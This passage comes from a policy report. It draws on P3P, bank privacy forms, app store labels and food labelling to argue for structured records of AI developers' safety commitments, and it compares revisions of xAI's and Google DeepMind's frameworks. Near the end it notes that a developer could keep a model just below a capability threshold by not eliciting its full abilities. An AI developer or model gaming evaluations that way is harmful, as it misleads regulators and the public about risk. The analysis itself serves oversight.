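Sites certified by TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had errors at almost exactly the same rate as the whole sample. TRUSTe had certified 391 of the sites with compact policies, and 134 of those (34%) had errors. TRUSTe responded that its reviews didn't routinely cover P3P and that it didn't expect to add it.

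### Copied codes and the dispute between Microsoft and Google

Some of the errors were typos, but many sites had copied a code that made their cookies work. Internet Explorer sometimes treated a site's own content as third-party if it appeared inside a frame on another page, and then blocked its cookies. Microsoft suggested on its support website that sites fix this by sending `CAO PSA OUR`, which is invalid because it omits what data the site collects and how long the site keeps it. Leon and colleagues found this exact policy 2,756 times, about a quarter of all the faulty ones. Microsoft removed the page soon after the researchers published their findings.

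A post on a blog run by the publisher O'Reilly recommended a longer code that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". The researchers found it 4,360 times. It had none of the errors their program could detect, so these sites counted as error-free. But when they checked 30 of the sites by hand, they couldn't find a privacy policy at 15, including those of Harvard's economics department and a member of Congress. None of the policies they did find matched the code. Counting all 4,360 as wrong would raise the share of faulty compact policies from 34% to 47%.

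In February 2012, after news that Google had got around cookie blocking in Apple's Safari browser, Microsoft accused Google of bypassing Internet Explorer's privacy settings too. Google's compact policy was a sentence similar to Facebook's. Google replied that it was impractical to follow P3P and still offer modern web features.

Google violated the standard, which requires companies to make compact statements in good faith. But Microsoft was in a weak position to complain. Its support page had recommended an invalid code, its msn.com and microsoft.com sites had faulty policies in 2010, and its browser could have rejected Google's sentence with a simple check for valid tokens.

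By then, hardly anyone was working on P3P. W3C had closed the working group in 2006 because too few companies were taking part, and it formally retired the 2006 version in 2018.

### Why P3P failed

People who worked on P3P or opposed it have offered four main explanations for its failure: too little browser support, an industry that mostly wanted to avoid legislation, a complicated vocabulary, and a lack of enforcement. These explanations account for different parts of the failure.

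Rigo Wenning, W3C's privacy spokesman, told Out-Law News (2009), "We did not manage to convince the browsers, that's the big failure." Firefox, Safari and Chrome never built P3P in, and Internet Explorer used it mostly to filter cookies, so few people knew it existed. There is some evidence that people would have used the information. In a laboratory experiment with 89 shoppers, a search engine showed privacy ratings based on P3P policies, and a significant number paid more to buy from sites with better ratings. The lack of browser support helps explain why few companies adopted P3P, but it doesn't explain the false declarations. If other browsers had copied Internet Explorer's filter, companies would have had even more reason to send fake policies.

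The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, saw P3P as a way for industry to put off privacy laws. EPIC's *Pretty Poor Privacy* (2000), written with the group Junkbusters, predicted that few sites would adopt the standard and that it would delay other efforts to protect privacy. World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* also describes avoiding legislation as part of industry's motive. The timing is consistent with this, since Cranor says companies had largely lost interest by 2002, when the government was no longer pressuring them. But it's hard to show that Congress would have passed a privacy law without P3P, and industry's wish to avoid legislation doesn't explain why a university department copied a code from a blog.

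EPIC also made the less famous prediction that P3P would shut out websites with good privacy practices that lacked the code. Internet Explorer blocked third-party cookies that came without a compact policy, however well the company treated people's data, so even harmless sites had a reason to copy one.

Complexity caused many honest mistakes. Online shops used the "historical" purpose, which was for archives that a law requires, and many companies confused the four kinds of profiling. Full policies help to distinguish confusion from evasion, since a company that had also written one had probably tried to follow the standard. Of the sites that misused the token for decisions about identified people, 40% had a full policy, compared with only 7% of the much larger group with missing tokens. Complexity therefore seems to account for a minority of the errors, and some, such as sending `HONK`,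 were deliberate.

Cranor puts most of the blame on weak incentives and missing enforcement. Officials from Europe, Ontario and New York said in 2002 that a P3P policy was as binding as a prose one, but by June 2012 no regulator had publicly taken action over a P3P policy. The law required government websites to have machine-readable policies, and a 2005 study that Cranor and colleagues cite found syntax errors on 13% of these sites, compared with 69% of P3P sites that displayed a seal from BBBOnline, another certification programme. This suggests that a legal duty made agencies more careful, although a study of syntax can't show whether their policies were true.

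Cranor and Wenning both worked on the standard, so they have an incentive to blame regulators and browser makers instead of its design. Still, the lack of enforcement best explains the false declarations, if we count the browser's role as part of it. Internet Explorer rewarded companies for sending a policy, and nobody checked whether the policy was true. Low adoption probably had more to do with too little browser support and political pressure.

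### Which automatic uses would reward a false safety record

A false entry in a safety record would gain a developer little if researchers only used the records to write comparisons. It would gain much more if software used them to hand out contracts or permissions:

| Automatic use | What a false entry could gain | Check it would need |
|---|---|---|
| A government's purchasing system accepts only models whose developers promise outside testing | a contract | an official compares the record with the framework, and the tester confirms the test |
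| A cloud marketplace lists only models marked "safeguards in place" | customers | the marketplace or an outside evaluator tests the safeguards |
| A developer's own software allows a release once every safeguard field is complete | an earlier release | someone outside the product team reviews the evidence for each field |
| A regulator's software selects developers for inspection based on gaps in their records | less scrutiny | the regulator also inspects some developers with clean records |
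| An insurer sets premiums according to how firm the commitments are | a lower premium | the insurer can inspect the company and refuse claims if the record was false |

With only twelve developers, a buyer could check by hand whether each record matches its framework. But a developer could ignore both its record and its framework even if the two match, and a purchasing system that relied only on published documents would not detect this.

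The more records a buyer audits, the less a developer can expect to gain by lying. Suppose an audit always catches a false record. If the buyer audits one record in ten, a developer that lies still wins the contract nine times out of ten, so lying pays unless the penalty is more than nine times the profit. If the buyer audits every record before awarding a contract, a developer can't win one by lying.

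Release gates need particular care because the people filling in the record may also be under pressure to launch. If staff had been required to record whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, they could have entered "no" because OpenAI's substitute tests hadn't demonstrated it. The gate should let staff enter "unknown", and that answer should stop the release until someone independent of the launch has reviewed it.

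Software should also treat missing information differently from how P3P did. P3P tokens were mostly admissions, so leaving one out made a company look better. Most fields in a safety record describe protections, so an omission would usually make the developer look worse. But leaving out exceptions would make a promise look firmer. A purchasing system should therefore reject a record with an empty exceptions field or an unrecognised value. A developer with no exceptions would have to write "none".

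These rules would reject `AMZN` but not the code from the O'Reilly blog, which was valid but false. Leon and colleagues expected that companies would have corrected faulty policies if Internet Explorer had rejected them, but that errors software can't easily detect might have become more common. A developer that wanted a contract could likewise fill in every field with plausible values.

A strict filter could also put honest developers at a disadvantage, just as Internet Explorer would probably have blocked Facebook's cookies if Facebook had posted an accurate policy. If a purchasing system accepts only "must", a company that truthfully enters "aims to" loses the contract to one that exaggerates. The buyer could avoid this by letting developers explain any entry that fails the filter and having an official decide. A government usually has months to choose an AI model, so it has time for this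 kind of review, whereas a browser had to decide about each cookie almost instantly.

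## Standard privacy labels for human readers

W3C designed P3P for browsers, and few people ever saw a P3P policy. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, including Cranor, tried putting the same kind of information into a table for people, modelled on food nutrition labels. In experiments, people answered questions better with this label than with an ordinary privacy policy. American banks and Apple's and Google's app stores also use standard notices, but the companies fill these in themselves and make many mistakes.

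### Standard headings, standard terms and tables

Giving every policy the same headings doesn't help much if companies still write their own text under them. In 2009, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, tested three formats on 749 internet users:

- **Ordinary policies**, which each company wrote in its own way
- **Layered notices**, one-screen summaries with the same headings for every company but free text under each heading
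- **Privacy Finder reports**, short lists that a program generated from P3P policies, mostly in standard wording, although companies could add some text of their own

People were faster with both standard formats, layered notices and Privacy Finder reports, than with ordinary policies. They were less accurate with layered notices, but more accurate on the harder questions with Privacy Finder reports. They still couldn't reliably understand the policies in any format, and they disliked all three about equally.

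A layered notice is much like a safety framework that follows the Frontier Model Forum's five headings, while a Privacy Finder report is closer to a vocabulary with defined values. The study is therefore some evidence that AI developers would need to share defined values as well as headings.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the question. Kelley (2010), in *Thesis Proposal Slides*, gives three examples about an invented company called Acme:

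| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Does Acme use cookies? | 98% |
| Can Acme add you to its email marketing list? | 71% |
| Can Acme give your address to a marketing company that might add you to its own list? | 52% |

People could answer the first question by scanning for the word "cookies", but for the last one they had to work out what the policy's statements about sharing and marketing meant together. Most of the important questions about safety frameworks, such as whether an exception on one page applies to a safeguard on another, also require readers to combine statements.

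Kelley, Cranor and colleagues designed the nutrition label with the help of five focus groups. It was a grid whose ten rows were kinds of information, such as contact details and location, and whose columns were things a company might do with that information, such as telemarketing or sharing it with other companies. One of four symbols in each cell showed whether the company used the information that way and what choice people had about it.

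In a laboratory study published in 2009, 24 people did eight tasks with privacy labels and ordinary privacy policies. They found information faster and more accurately with the label, and enjoyed using it more. In 2010, the same researchers followed this with an online study of 764 people, each of whom saw one of five formats. Three used standard terms: the full label, a shorter label, and a short text with no table. The other two were a full policy and a layered notice of the kind that real companies published.

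Kelley (2012) reported in *Thesis Defense Slides* that the standard formats did better than the other two. Participants also preferred the standard formats, and complained that the full policy was "torture to read and understand".

The short text had the standard terms but no table, and it was in the group that did better, so a table can't have been essential to the improvement. But the short text was also much shorter than a full policy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of standard terms from the effect of having less to read.

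The table probably helps most when people compare companies. Kelley pointed out that people learn where to look and can put two labels side by side. The label also showed what a company didn't do, which ordinary policies often leave out. A table of safety commitments would show gaps in the same way.

Other evidence on summary tables is less encouraging. In a guide for British businesses, the Behavioural Insights Team (2019) listed them among techniques with mixed evidence. In a study of 454 participants, Méndez and Such (2026) compared ordinary text, two versions of the nutrition label, an interactive chart and an animated policy that unfolds as people scroll. The animated version was more engaging than text and seemed clearer, but it only matched the other formats on comprehension.

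### Comparing thousands of banks

In 1999, Congress required American banks to send their customers a privacy notice every year. The first notices were long and hard to compare, even when two banks had identical practices, so eight federal agencies published a two-page model form in 2009. Banks don't have to use it, but a bank that does can rely on it to meet the disclosure rules.

The agencies wanted a form for people to read. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision released a report on the prototype (OTS, 2006), in which the designers said they tested it only on paper, in black and white. They aimed for comprehension, comparability and compliance, and avoided any wording that might push customers towards a particular decision.

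The main part of the form is a table with up to seven rows. Each row gives a reason for sharing customers' information, such as joint marketing with other financial companies. For each reason, the bank answers two questions:

| Does the bank share? | Can you limit this sharing? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | We don't share | the bank doesn't share for this reason |
| Yes | Yes | the bank shares, but customers can opt out |
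| Yes | No | the bank shares, and customers can't opt out |
| Yes | We don't share | a contradiction |

The fixed wording made it possible for a program to read the forms. Cranor, Idouchi and colleagues (2013), in *Are They Actually Any Different?*, did this in four steps:

1. They took 6,701 institutions from a federal directory and searched each one's website for the form's title, which is the same everywhere except for the bank's name.
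2. They downloaded 52,564 files and checked each for 25 phrases that always appear in the form.
3. They kept the best match for each institution if it had at least 21 of the phrases. After they removed some forms that belonged to other banks, 3,422 were left.
4. Their program copied the answers from each form into a spreadsheet.

The researchers then checked a random sample of 50 forms by hand. Depending on the section, the program had read between 90% and 100% of them correctly. The results for five of the seven reasons were:

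| Reason for sharing | Doesn't share | Shares, with opt-out | Shares, no opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own marketing | 1,373 | 85 | 1,898 |
| Joint marketing | 2,518 | 86 | 748 |
| Affiliates' everyday business (creditworthiness)* | 3,040 | 272 | 19 |
| Marketing by affiliates* | 834 | 328 | 4 |
| Marketing by other companies* | 3,192 | 106 | 4 |

*\*The law requires an opt-out. An affiliate is a company under the same ownership.*

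Similar banks often had quite different practices. The researchers had forms from 73 of the 100 largest publicly traded banks. Of these, 38 shared information for joint marketing without offering an opt-out, nine shared it but offered one, and 26 didn't share it at all. Among eleven popular credit card companies, only GE Capital, U.S. Bank and Wells Fargo said they didn't share for joint marketing. Customers who cared about privacy could therefore choose a bank that shared less, but they would have had to look up every bank's form to find one. By 2014, Cranor had built a public website for comparing banks, which is discussed in the blog post *See How Your Bank's Privacy Policies Compare* (2014).

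The last column of the table also shows possible violations of the law. In the three rows where an opt-out is compulsory, 24 institutions said they shared information and that customers couldn't limit it. Cranor and colleagues confirmed by hand that the program had read these forms correctly. Each institution had either broken the law or filled in its form incorrectly. The researchers asked why regulators hadn't already noticed, given that a few academics had found the cases with a web search and a parser.

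Fifteen banks contradicted themselves. Geneva State Bank, for example, answered "Yes" to whether it shared information for its own marketing, but "We don't share" to whether customers could limit that sharing. Merrimac Bank answered the second question "Yes, if we shared." A digital form could have rejected both answers before the banks published them.

This is the strongest evidence that a fixed form makes comparison easy. Once the program existed, reading another thousand forms took almost no extra work, whereas SaferAI's researchers had to score each safety framework by hand. But SaferAI was judging how good each framework was, while the program only recorded the banks' answers. The program also depended on banks using the exact wording. One bank caused a parsing error by typing "open and account" instead of "open an account", and another rewrote whole rows of the table.

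### How the bank form hides information

Other parts of the bank form are standard but almost useless. Each bank must list exactly six kinds of information it collects. One must be the customer's Social Security number, and the bank picks the other five from a list of 23. If a bank leaves out credit scores, a reader can't tell whether it doesn't collect them or chose five other items.

Banks mostly seem to have picked the options listed first. They had to choose five from a list of 34 occasions on which they collect information, and the five most common answers were the first five on the list. Some options also overlap, such as "transaction history" and "transaction or loss history".

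A safety form that asked each developer for its "three main safeguards" would have the same problem, because a company with three safeguards would look just like a company with twenty. The form should either let developers list all their safeguards or include every safeguard and require an answer for each.

The form also seems to have replaced longer policies. In the random sample of 50 banks, only 19 had a separate online privacy policy. The rest used the model form alone, which left readers nowhere to find more detail. Cranor and colleagues thought the legal protection for banks that use the form might be partly responsible. If a regulator accepted structured records as proof that an AI developer had published its framework, the developer might likewise stop explaining its commitments.

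More recently, banks have had the opposite problem of too many policies, because their websites and apps need further notices under other laws. In *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, Xian, Tran and colleagues studied 2,073 banks that together hold 97% of the assets in federally insured banks, and found that a bank's policies often conflicted. Some banks denied in the standard form that they shared information but disclosed elsewhere that they did. OpenAI's two overlapping frameworks could cause a similar problem, because a record that covered only one of them might be accurate and still mislead readers about what the company had promised.

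### Labels that app makers fill in

Apple began requiring privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google followed with a "Data safety" section for Android apps in 2022. An Apple label sorts the data an app collects into three groups: data used to track people across other companies' apps and websites, data linked to their identity, and data not linked to it. Google's version separates data the developer collects from data it shares. In both stores, developers fill in the labels themselves.

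Researchers can check some of these labels by running an app and recording what it sends over the internet. Koch and colleagues tested 1,687 iPhone apps this way in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022). At least 276 of the apps (16%) sent data that their labels didn't mention. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers only opened each app, without logging in or using its features.

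A later study looked at purposes as well. Xiao and colleagues built a tool called Lalaine, which compares an app's data flows with its label and tries to infer why the app is sending the data. They ran it on 5,102 iPhone apps for a paper published in 2023 and found three kinds of mismatch:

- The label leaves out data that the app sends.
- The label includes the data but gives the wrong purpose.
- The label gives some of the purposes but not all of them.

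Mismatches were widespread, and missing data was the most common kind. Readers would find the third kind hardest to suspect, because the label looks complete and everything in it is true.

Google's labels have similar problems. In 2023, Mozilla compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' own privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Google reasonably objected that Mozilla was comparing labels for single apps with policies that cover a company's whole range of products, but this doesn't explain every discrepancy. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues analysed the labels of 1.1 million Android apps and found some that were internally inconsistent, as well as signs that developers were reporting both too much and too little.

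Overreporting is hard to explain as deception, since it makes an app look worse. Li and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps and interviewed them. Many of the developers' errors came from misunderstanding Apple's terms. For example, Apple says an app "collects" data only if the data leaves the phone and the developer or its partners can access it for longer than is needed to answer the app's request. A developer who used the everyday meaning could easily fill in the label incorrectly.

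Developers also didn't always know what their apps did with data. Most apps include ready-made components from other companies, for purposes such as advertising or measuring how people use the app, and these components may send data themselves. To fill in the label correctly, a developer has to find out what every component does and keep checking as components change.

Shared definitions can also mislead readers. Google doesn't count it as "sharing" when a developer passes data to a company that processes it on the developer's behalf. This rule is reasonable because almost every app uses some outside service, but people who see "no data shared" may not expect it. Lin and colleagues interviewed 12 Android users and 12 iPhone users for a study published in 2024, and participants were surprised by what Google's definitions left out. Most also missed important information because they didn't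 tap to expand the label's sections.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for a 2022 study and found that Apple's labels were also hard to use because of unfamiliar terms and a confusing layout. Such a small sample can't show how common these problems are, but the results are consistent with what Kelley had found about Android's older permission screens, which people mostly ignored.

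A better label can still influence some decisions. Kelley asked 250 people online to choose between pairs of apps, where one app in each pair requested less access to their phone. Some people saw Android's usual permission screens, and others saw a checklist called "Privacy Facts" on the app's main page. With the checklist, a larger share of people chose the app that requested less access in four of the six pairs, and in one of those the share doubled from 26% to 52%. But the share fell in the other two pairs, and people were generally less willing to choose the more private app if its competitor was a famous brand.

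Noticing a privacy option doesn't necessarily lead people to use it. Cranor (2022) told California's privacy agency about tests of icons for links that let people opt out of the sale of their data. The icons made people more likely to notice the links, but not significantly more motivated to click them.

### Which results apply to expert readers

Unlike someone downloading a word game, auditors and regulators read safety frameworks as part of their job. They can spend hours on one and look up terms they don't know, so the finding that people ignore labels probably doesn't apply to them. It would apply to ordinary chatbot users, so a public label for AI safety commitments might have little direct effect even if experts found the underlying records very useful.

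The gains in speed also matter less for experts, who have only twelve frameworks to read, but standard terms would probably still help them, since the privacy experts in the study by Reidenberg and colleagues also needed clear wording. Li's interviews suggest that defining a term isn't enough, though, because developers misread Apple's definitions even while looking at them. AI developers would need worked examples and somebody to answer their questions, especially for terms like "deployment" that they already use in their own way.

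The bank results carry over best, because comparing forms by program doesn't depend on a reader's patience or motivation. They apply most directly to yes-or-no commitments. A safety form could ask whether the developer promises outside testing, promises to publish the results, and can make exceptions. The answers would be easy to compare and check for contradictions. Capability thresholds are harder, because yes-or-no answers are comparable only if developers mean roughly the same thing by the question, as banks did with joint marketing.

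The same safety records could also serve several kinds of reader. Cranor describes a demonstration that generated privacy "nutrition labels" automatically from P3P policies. A program could similarly turn safety records into a one-page table for journalists and a detailed one for auditors, so developers wouldn't have to fill in two forms that might conflict.

AI developers should find it easier than app makers to fill in a form correctly, at least when the form covers only their promises. They wrote the promises themselves, and their lawyers can check the answers. Outsiders can also compare each completed form with the published framework.

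A form that covered what developers actually do would be much harder to check. Koch and colleagues could find false labels because anyone can download an app and watch its traffic. Outsiders can test some of a released model's safeguards in a similar way, but they can't see how a company protects its model weights or supervises the models it uses internally. They would have little chance of catching false answers about either.

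## Food labels: effects on buyers and on manufacturers

Food labels are easier to check than privacy labels because a laboratory can measure what is in the packet. They also describe the product itself, so a manufacturer that wants a better label usually has to change the recipe. Buyers respond to food labels only a little on average, but manufacturers have sometimes changed their products a lot.

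### What makes two labels comparable

The American rules for nutrition labels, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), run to dozens of pages because each number on a label depends on several definitions:

- **Nutrients:** manufacturers have to use a fixed list of names in a fixed order, and can't add nutrients that aren't on the list.
- **Serving size:** this comes from official figures for how much people usually eat at one time. A package with less than twice that amount counts as one serving, so a company can't halve the calories on a small bottle by calling it two servings.
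- **Rounding:** calories above 50 go to the nearest ten, and less than half a gram of fat counts as zero.
- **Testing:** the sample combines 12 packages, each from a different randomly chosen shipping case, and the laboratory uses published standard methods where they exist.
- **Permitted error:** a label generally breaks the rules if the test finds over 20% more calories, sugar, fat or sodium than it declares.

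Suppose a serving of cereal contains 3 g of protein, 24 g of carbohydrate and 2 g of fat. One permitted method counts four calories for each gram of protein or carbohydrate and nine for each gram of fat:

```
(3 × 4) + (24 × 4) + (2 × 9) = 126, which rounds to 130
130 × 1.2 = 156, the most a test should find
```

When a food contains both natural and added sugar, the manufacturer has to keep written records to support its figure for added sugar, because a laboratory test of the finished product can measure only the total.

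Safety thresholds for AI have hardly any of these definitions:

| | Sugar in a cereal | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | grams | none agreed |
| Reference amount | official serving size | tools available in 2021 (OpenAI); no generative AI (Google DeepMind) |
| Test | standard laboratory methods | tests that the developer chooses |
| Permitted error | 20% | not defined |

A structured vocabulary could make developers state their reference amount, but it couldn't supply the missing unit. "Significant help to novices" would still be as vague as "a fair amount of sugar" on a food label. Some commitments do have units, such as months between tests. METR's example tier for hacking comes fairly close to having one. It covers models that solve eight-hour challenges half the time, but two developers' results would be comparable only if they used the same challenges and testing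 methods.

### How much buyers change

In *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. With labels, people consumed 6.6% less energy and 10.6% less fat. They also ate 13.5% more vegetables, although only five studies measured this. According to World Obesity's summary of this research, *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, labels made no significant difference to how much sodium, saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people consumed.

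A more recent review is stricter and covers only calorie labels. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, included 25 studies that objectively measured what people chose or ate, most of them in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. Their main results come from the randomised trials:

| Outcome | People | Effect, in standard deviations | Effect on a 600-calorie meal | Certainty |
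|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories chosen | 9,850 | 0.06 lower | 11 fewer (1.8%) | high |
| Calories eaten | 2,134 | 0.19 lower | 35 fewer (5.9%) | low |

The reviewers put all the trials on a common scale by measuring each effect in standard deviations. They then converted the averages back into calories, using a standard deviation of 185 calories for a typical British adult's meal. In the first row, an effect of 0.06 standard deviations is about 11 calories (0.06 × 185).

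The estimate for calories eaten has low certainty because the trials took place in laboratories and lasted less than a day, and nearly all had other weaknesses. The older review's 6.6% is close to that estimate. The 1.8% is a safer estimate of how much calorie labels change people's choices. Clarke and colleagues think even an effect of that size could matter for public health if it applied to enough people.

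Simple warnings may work better than numbers. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* pooled 134 studies and found that warnings about a nutrient multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, compared with 1.5 for traffic-light colours.

Since June 2016, Chile has required manufacturers to print a black warning octagon on the front of a package for each of four measures (sugar, calories, sodium and saturated fat) that exceeds a legal limit. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) used Walmart's sales records and found that sales of breakfast cereals with a warning fell by 26% relative to those without one. The absolute fall was probably smaller, because a shopper who switches to a cereal without a warning both lowers sales of the first group and raises sales of the second.

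The researchers also asked 1,500 people in Argentina, who hadn't seen the warnings, to estimate the sugar and calories in each cereal. When a cereal that people thought was low in calories got a warning, its relative sales fell by about 40% and stayed down. For cereals that people already thought were high in calories, the drop faded after six months. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, found that relative sales of soft drinks, whose sugar content people guessed very accurately, fell by only about 10%. The warnings seem to have worked mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs. They didn't get people to switch between categories, for example from cookies to fruit.

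### What manufacturers changed

In the studies that Shangguan and colleagues pooled, manufacturers cut the sodium in their products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%, though the review found no significant change in how much sodium buyers consumed. The manufacturers' sodium result rests on four studies and the trans fat result on three, and the true cut in trans fat could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 91%. The review found no significant difference between voluntary and compulsory labels, but it included too few studies of manufacturers to show whether a voluntary label would be enough to make them change.

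The United States announced in 2003 that labels would have to list trans fat. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality* cites a market analysis in which the average trans fat content of processed foods fell by 49% between 2007 and 2011, as companies voluntarily changed their recipes.

The rounding rule also let companies declare zero trans fat in products that contained some. Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012*, searched the ingredient lists of 4,340 popular products for partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat. They found them in 391 products, 330 of which (84%) declared "0 grams" of trans fat. Some of these may have contained only traces, but a person who ate five servings with 0.4 g each would consume 2 g of trans fat from food whose labels showed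 none.

Clapp and colleagues found comparable products without these oils in every category, so removing them was feasible. They concluded that labelling alone hadn't eliminated the oils, and supported the government's proposal to restrict them.

### Stopping just below the limit

In Chile, some cereal makers changed their recipes just enough to avoid a warning. Barahona and colleagues compared cereals before the law and two years after it took effect:

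| | First limit, per 100 g | Cereals above it in 2016 | Of those, below it by 2018 | Of those, just below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 350 | 55 | 13 | 8 |
| Sugar | 22.5 g | 27 | 9 | 6 |

Economists call this "bunching". Suppose three cereals contain 15 g, 24 g and 40 g of sugar per 100 g. The first has no warning, so its maker gains nothing from the law by cutting sugar. The second cereal's maker can avoid the warning by removing less than 2 g, but the law gives it no reason to remove more. The third would have to lose almost half its sugar, so its maker may decide to accept the warning.

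Some of this was a real improvement. Weighted by sales before the law, the cereals' average sugar content fell from 21.5 g to 19.1 g per 100 g, and their calories fell by 2.8%. In their later study, Barahona and colleagues found that reformulated products usually improved on several nutrients at once, with little sign that companies had made them worse on other nutrients.

Manufacturers were also partly gaming the limit. A cereal with 22.6 g of sugar carries a sugar warning and one with 22.4 g doesn't, although the difference is trivial for health. The shoppers Barahona and colleagues interviewed didn't seem to realise that companies might be aiming for the limit, so some people were probably more reassured by a missing warning than they should have been.

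The size of manufacturers' response depended heavily on how hard the product was to change. They reformulated nearly all the yogurts that had been above the sugar limit, but fewer than 10% of the cookies. A cheap sweetener can replace the sugar in yogurt without changing the taste much, but sugar also gives cookies bulk, and without it they may crumble.

Chile tightened its limits twice, on a timetable that companies knew from the start. By 2019, the sugar limit for solid food had fallen from 22.5 g to 10 g, and the bunching moved to the new limits in categories where recipes were cheap to change. *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* (Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues, 2025) applied the final limits to best-selling products from every year. The share above at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% in 2020. These figures can't prove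 that the warnings caused the change. The law also restricted advertising to children and banned schools from selling products with warnings, so manufacturers had other reasons to avoid the warnings.

A vocabulary for AI commitments could cause bunching too. Suppose the form recorded only whether a developer tests its models at least every six months. A company that tests once a year would have a reason to test more often, but Naver, which promised tests every three months, could switch to every six without changing its answer. Readers would notice that change if the form recorded the actual interval.

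Capability thresholds are more of a problem because developers usually run the tests themselves. Under METR's example tier, a model that solves 49% of the hacking challenges would fall short of the 50% that requires stronger safeguards. A developer could get that result by making the model less capable, which would be a real improvement, or by not trying very hard to draw out its abilities.

### Two routes from disclosure to behaviour

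Disclosure can lead readers to choose differently, or lead the company to change what it has to disclose. Chile's food warning labels did both. Walmart customers there bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar after the labels appeared. Part of the fall came from shoppers' choices, since it remained when Barahona and colleagues recalculated the figures as if no recipe had changed. The rest came from manufacturers changing their recipes.

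For cereals, Barahona and colleagues also built an economic model that separated shoppers' responses to the warnings from companies' responses. When only shoppers responded, the warnings made them better off by an amount worth 1.1% of what they spent on cereal. When companies could also change their prices and recipes, the gain was 70% larger. In the model, a limit that takes manufacturers into account should be stricter than one meant only to inform shoppers, and would cut sugar intake by a further 38%.

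Manufacturers changed their recipes partly because a warning on the label cost them sales. Few customers of AI developers choose a model for its safety commitments, so pressure on developers would have to come mostly from people other than customers.

Regulators are probably the most promising readers, since they can act on a record even if no customer looks at it. Similarly, Chile's ban on selling products with warning labels in schools applies whether or not students read the labels. Government purchasing rules could use records about AI models in the same way.

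Investors might care about a weak commitment if they thought it could lead to a lawsuit or a delayed release. But strong commitments can also delay releases, so some investors might prefer a company that promises less.

A developer's staff often know more about its safety practices than a public record would show. If disclosure works mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs, as it seems to have done with cereal, their own employer's record wouldn't influence them much. They might learn more from a competitor's. A researcher with offers from two companies can easily choose between them, and both companies have reason to care about that choice because good researchers are hard to replace.

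Comparison with rivals could raise or lower standards. If a shared format showed that every other leading developer promised outside testing, the last one might feel pressure to do the same. But a record of a rival's weak commitments could help OpenAI justify using its exception for a rival's conduct.

Even if these groups put pressure on developers, it's unclear what developers would change. An AI developer can make its record look better by changing "aims to" to "will" without doing anything differently, whereas a cereal maker can't remove a sugar warning by rewriting the package. If the law then holds the developer to its word, the developer may prefer to promise less. Disclosure is more likely to change what developers do when a field refers to something outsiders can observe, such as a published test report or a named outside tester who can confirm that the work took place.

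## Tracking changes and checking fulfilment

Structured records would make it easier to notice when a developer rewrites a promise. They would help less with checking whether the developer kept it, since that usually requires evidence from inside the company.

### xAI: from "would" to "may"

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework explaining what it would do if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. Its first step would be to "immediately notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies". In August, xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a version in which it "may" notify them, if it decides this is warranted. By June 2026, xAI (2026) had dropped this step and promised only to send authorities the incident reports that the law requires. As records, the three versions look like this:

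| Field | February 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | xAI learns of an imminent threat | xAI learns of an imminent threat and decides that notification is warranted | the law requires a report |
| Required action | notify and cooperate with law enforcement | the same | send the incident report to the authorities |
| Deadline | immediately | none stated | the legal deadline |
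| Firmness | will | may | will |
| Who decides | none stated | xAI | the law |

A program comparing the first two records would find a narrower trigger, a missing deadline and weaker wording. The firmness field returns to "will" in June 2026, but only because xAI is promising something it already has to do. A tracker that compared only the verbs would wrongly record this as a stronger commitment.

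In August, xAI made the same change from "would" to "may" in three other steps: cutting off users involved in an attack, shutting down a dangerous system, and reviewing the event afterwards. It also removed a promise to have outside experts try to break through its safeguards.

Other parts of the August version were stronger. The February draft covered only models that xAI had not started developing, and its thresholds were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The August version covered current models and set two actual limits. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In February, xAI said it intended to protect its models against theft by non-state actors, and in August it said it had done so.

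Labelling the whole revision "weaker" or "stronger" would therefore be misleading. The December 2025 version (xAI, 2025) kept both numerical limits and the "may" wording, but the June 2026 version has neither limit. xAI now promises it "will only proceed" with a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This is a firm commitment, but xAI gives no figure for an acceptable risk, so the threshold field would be nearly empty.

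### Google DeepMind: a reorganised framework

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) came out in February 2025 and version 3.0 in September. The company moved and reworded so much of the text that an ordinary text comparison would highlight changes on almost every page.

Existing services don't fully solve this problem. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* gives dates and a status for the document as a whole. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* offers readers a comparison on the day the text changes, which tells them when to look, but they still have to work out which edits matter. Records could reduce the revision to a short list:

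| Commitment | Field | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response if available safeguards may not be enough | Action | may put release or development on hold | none stated |
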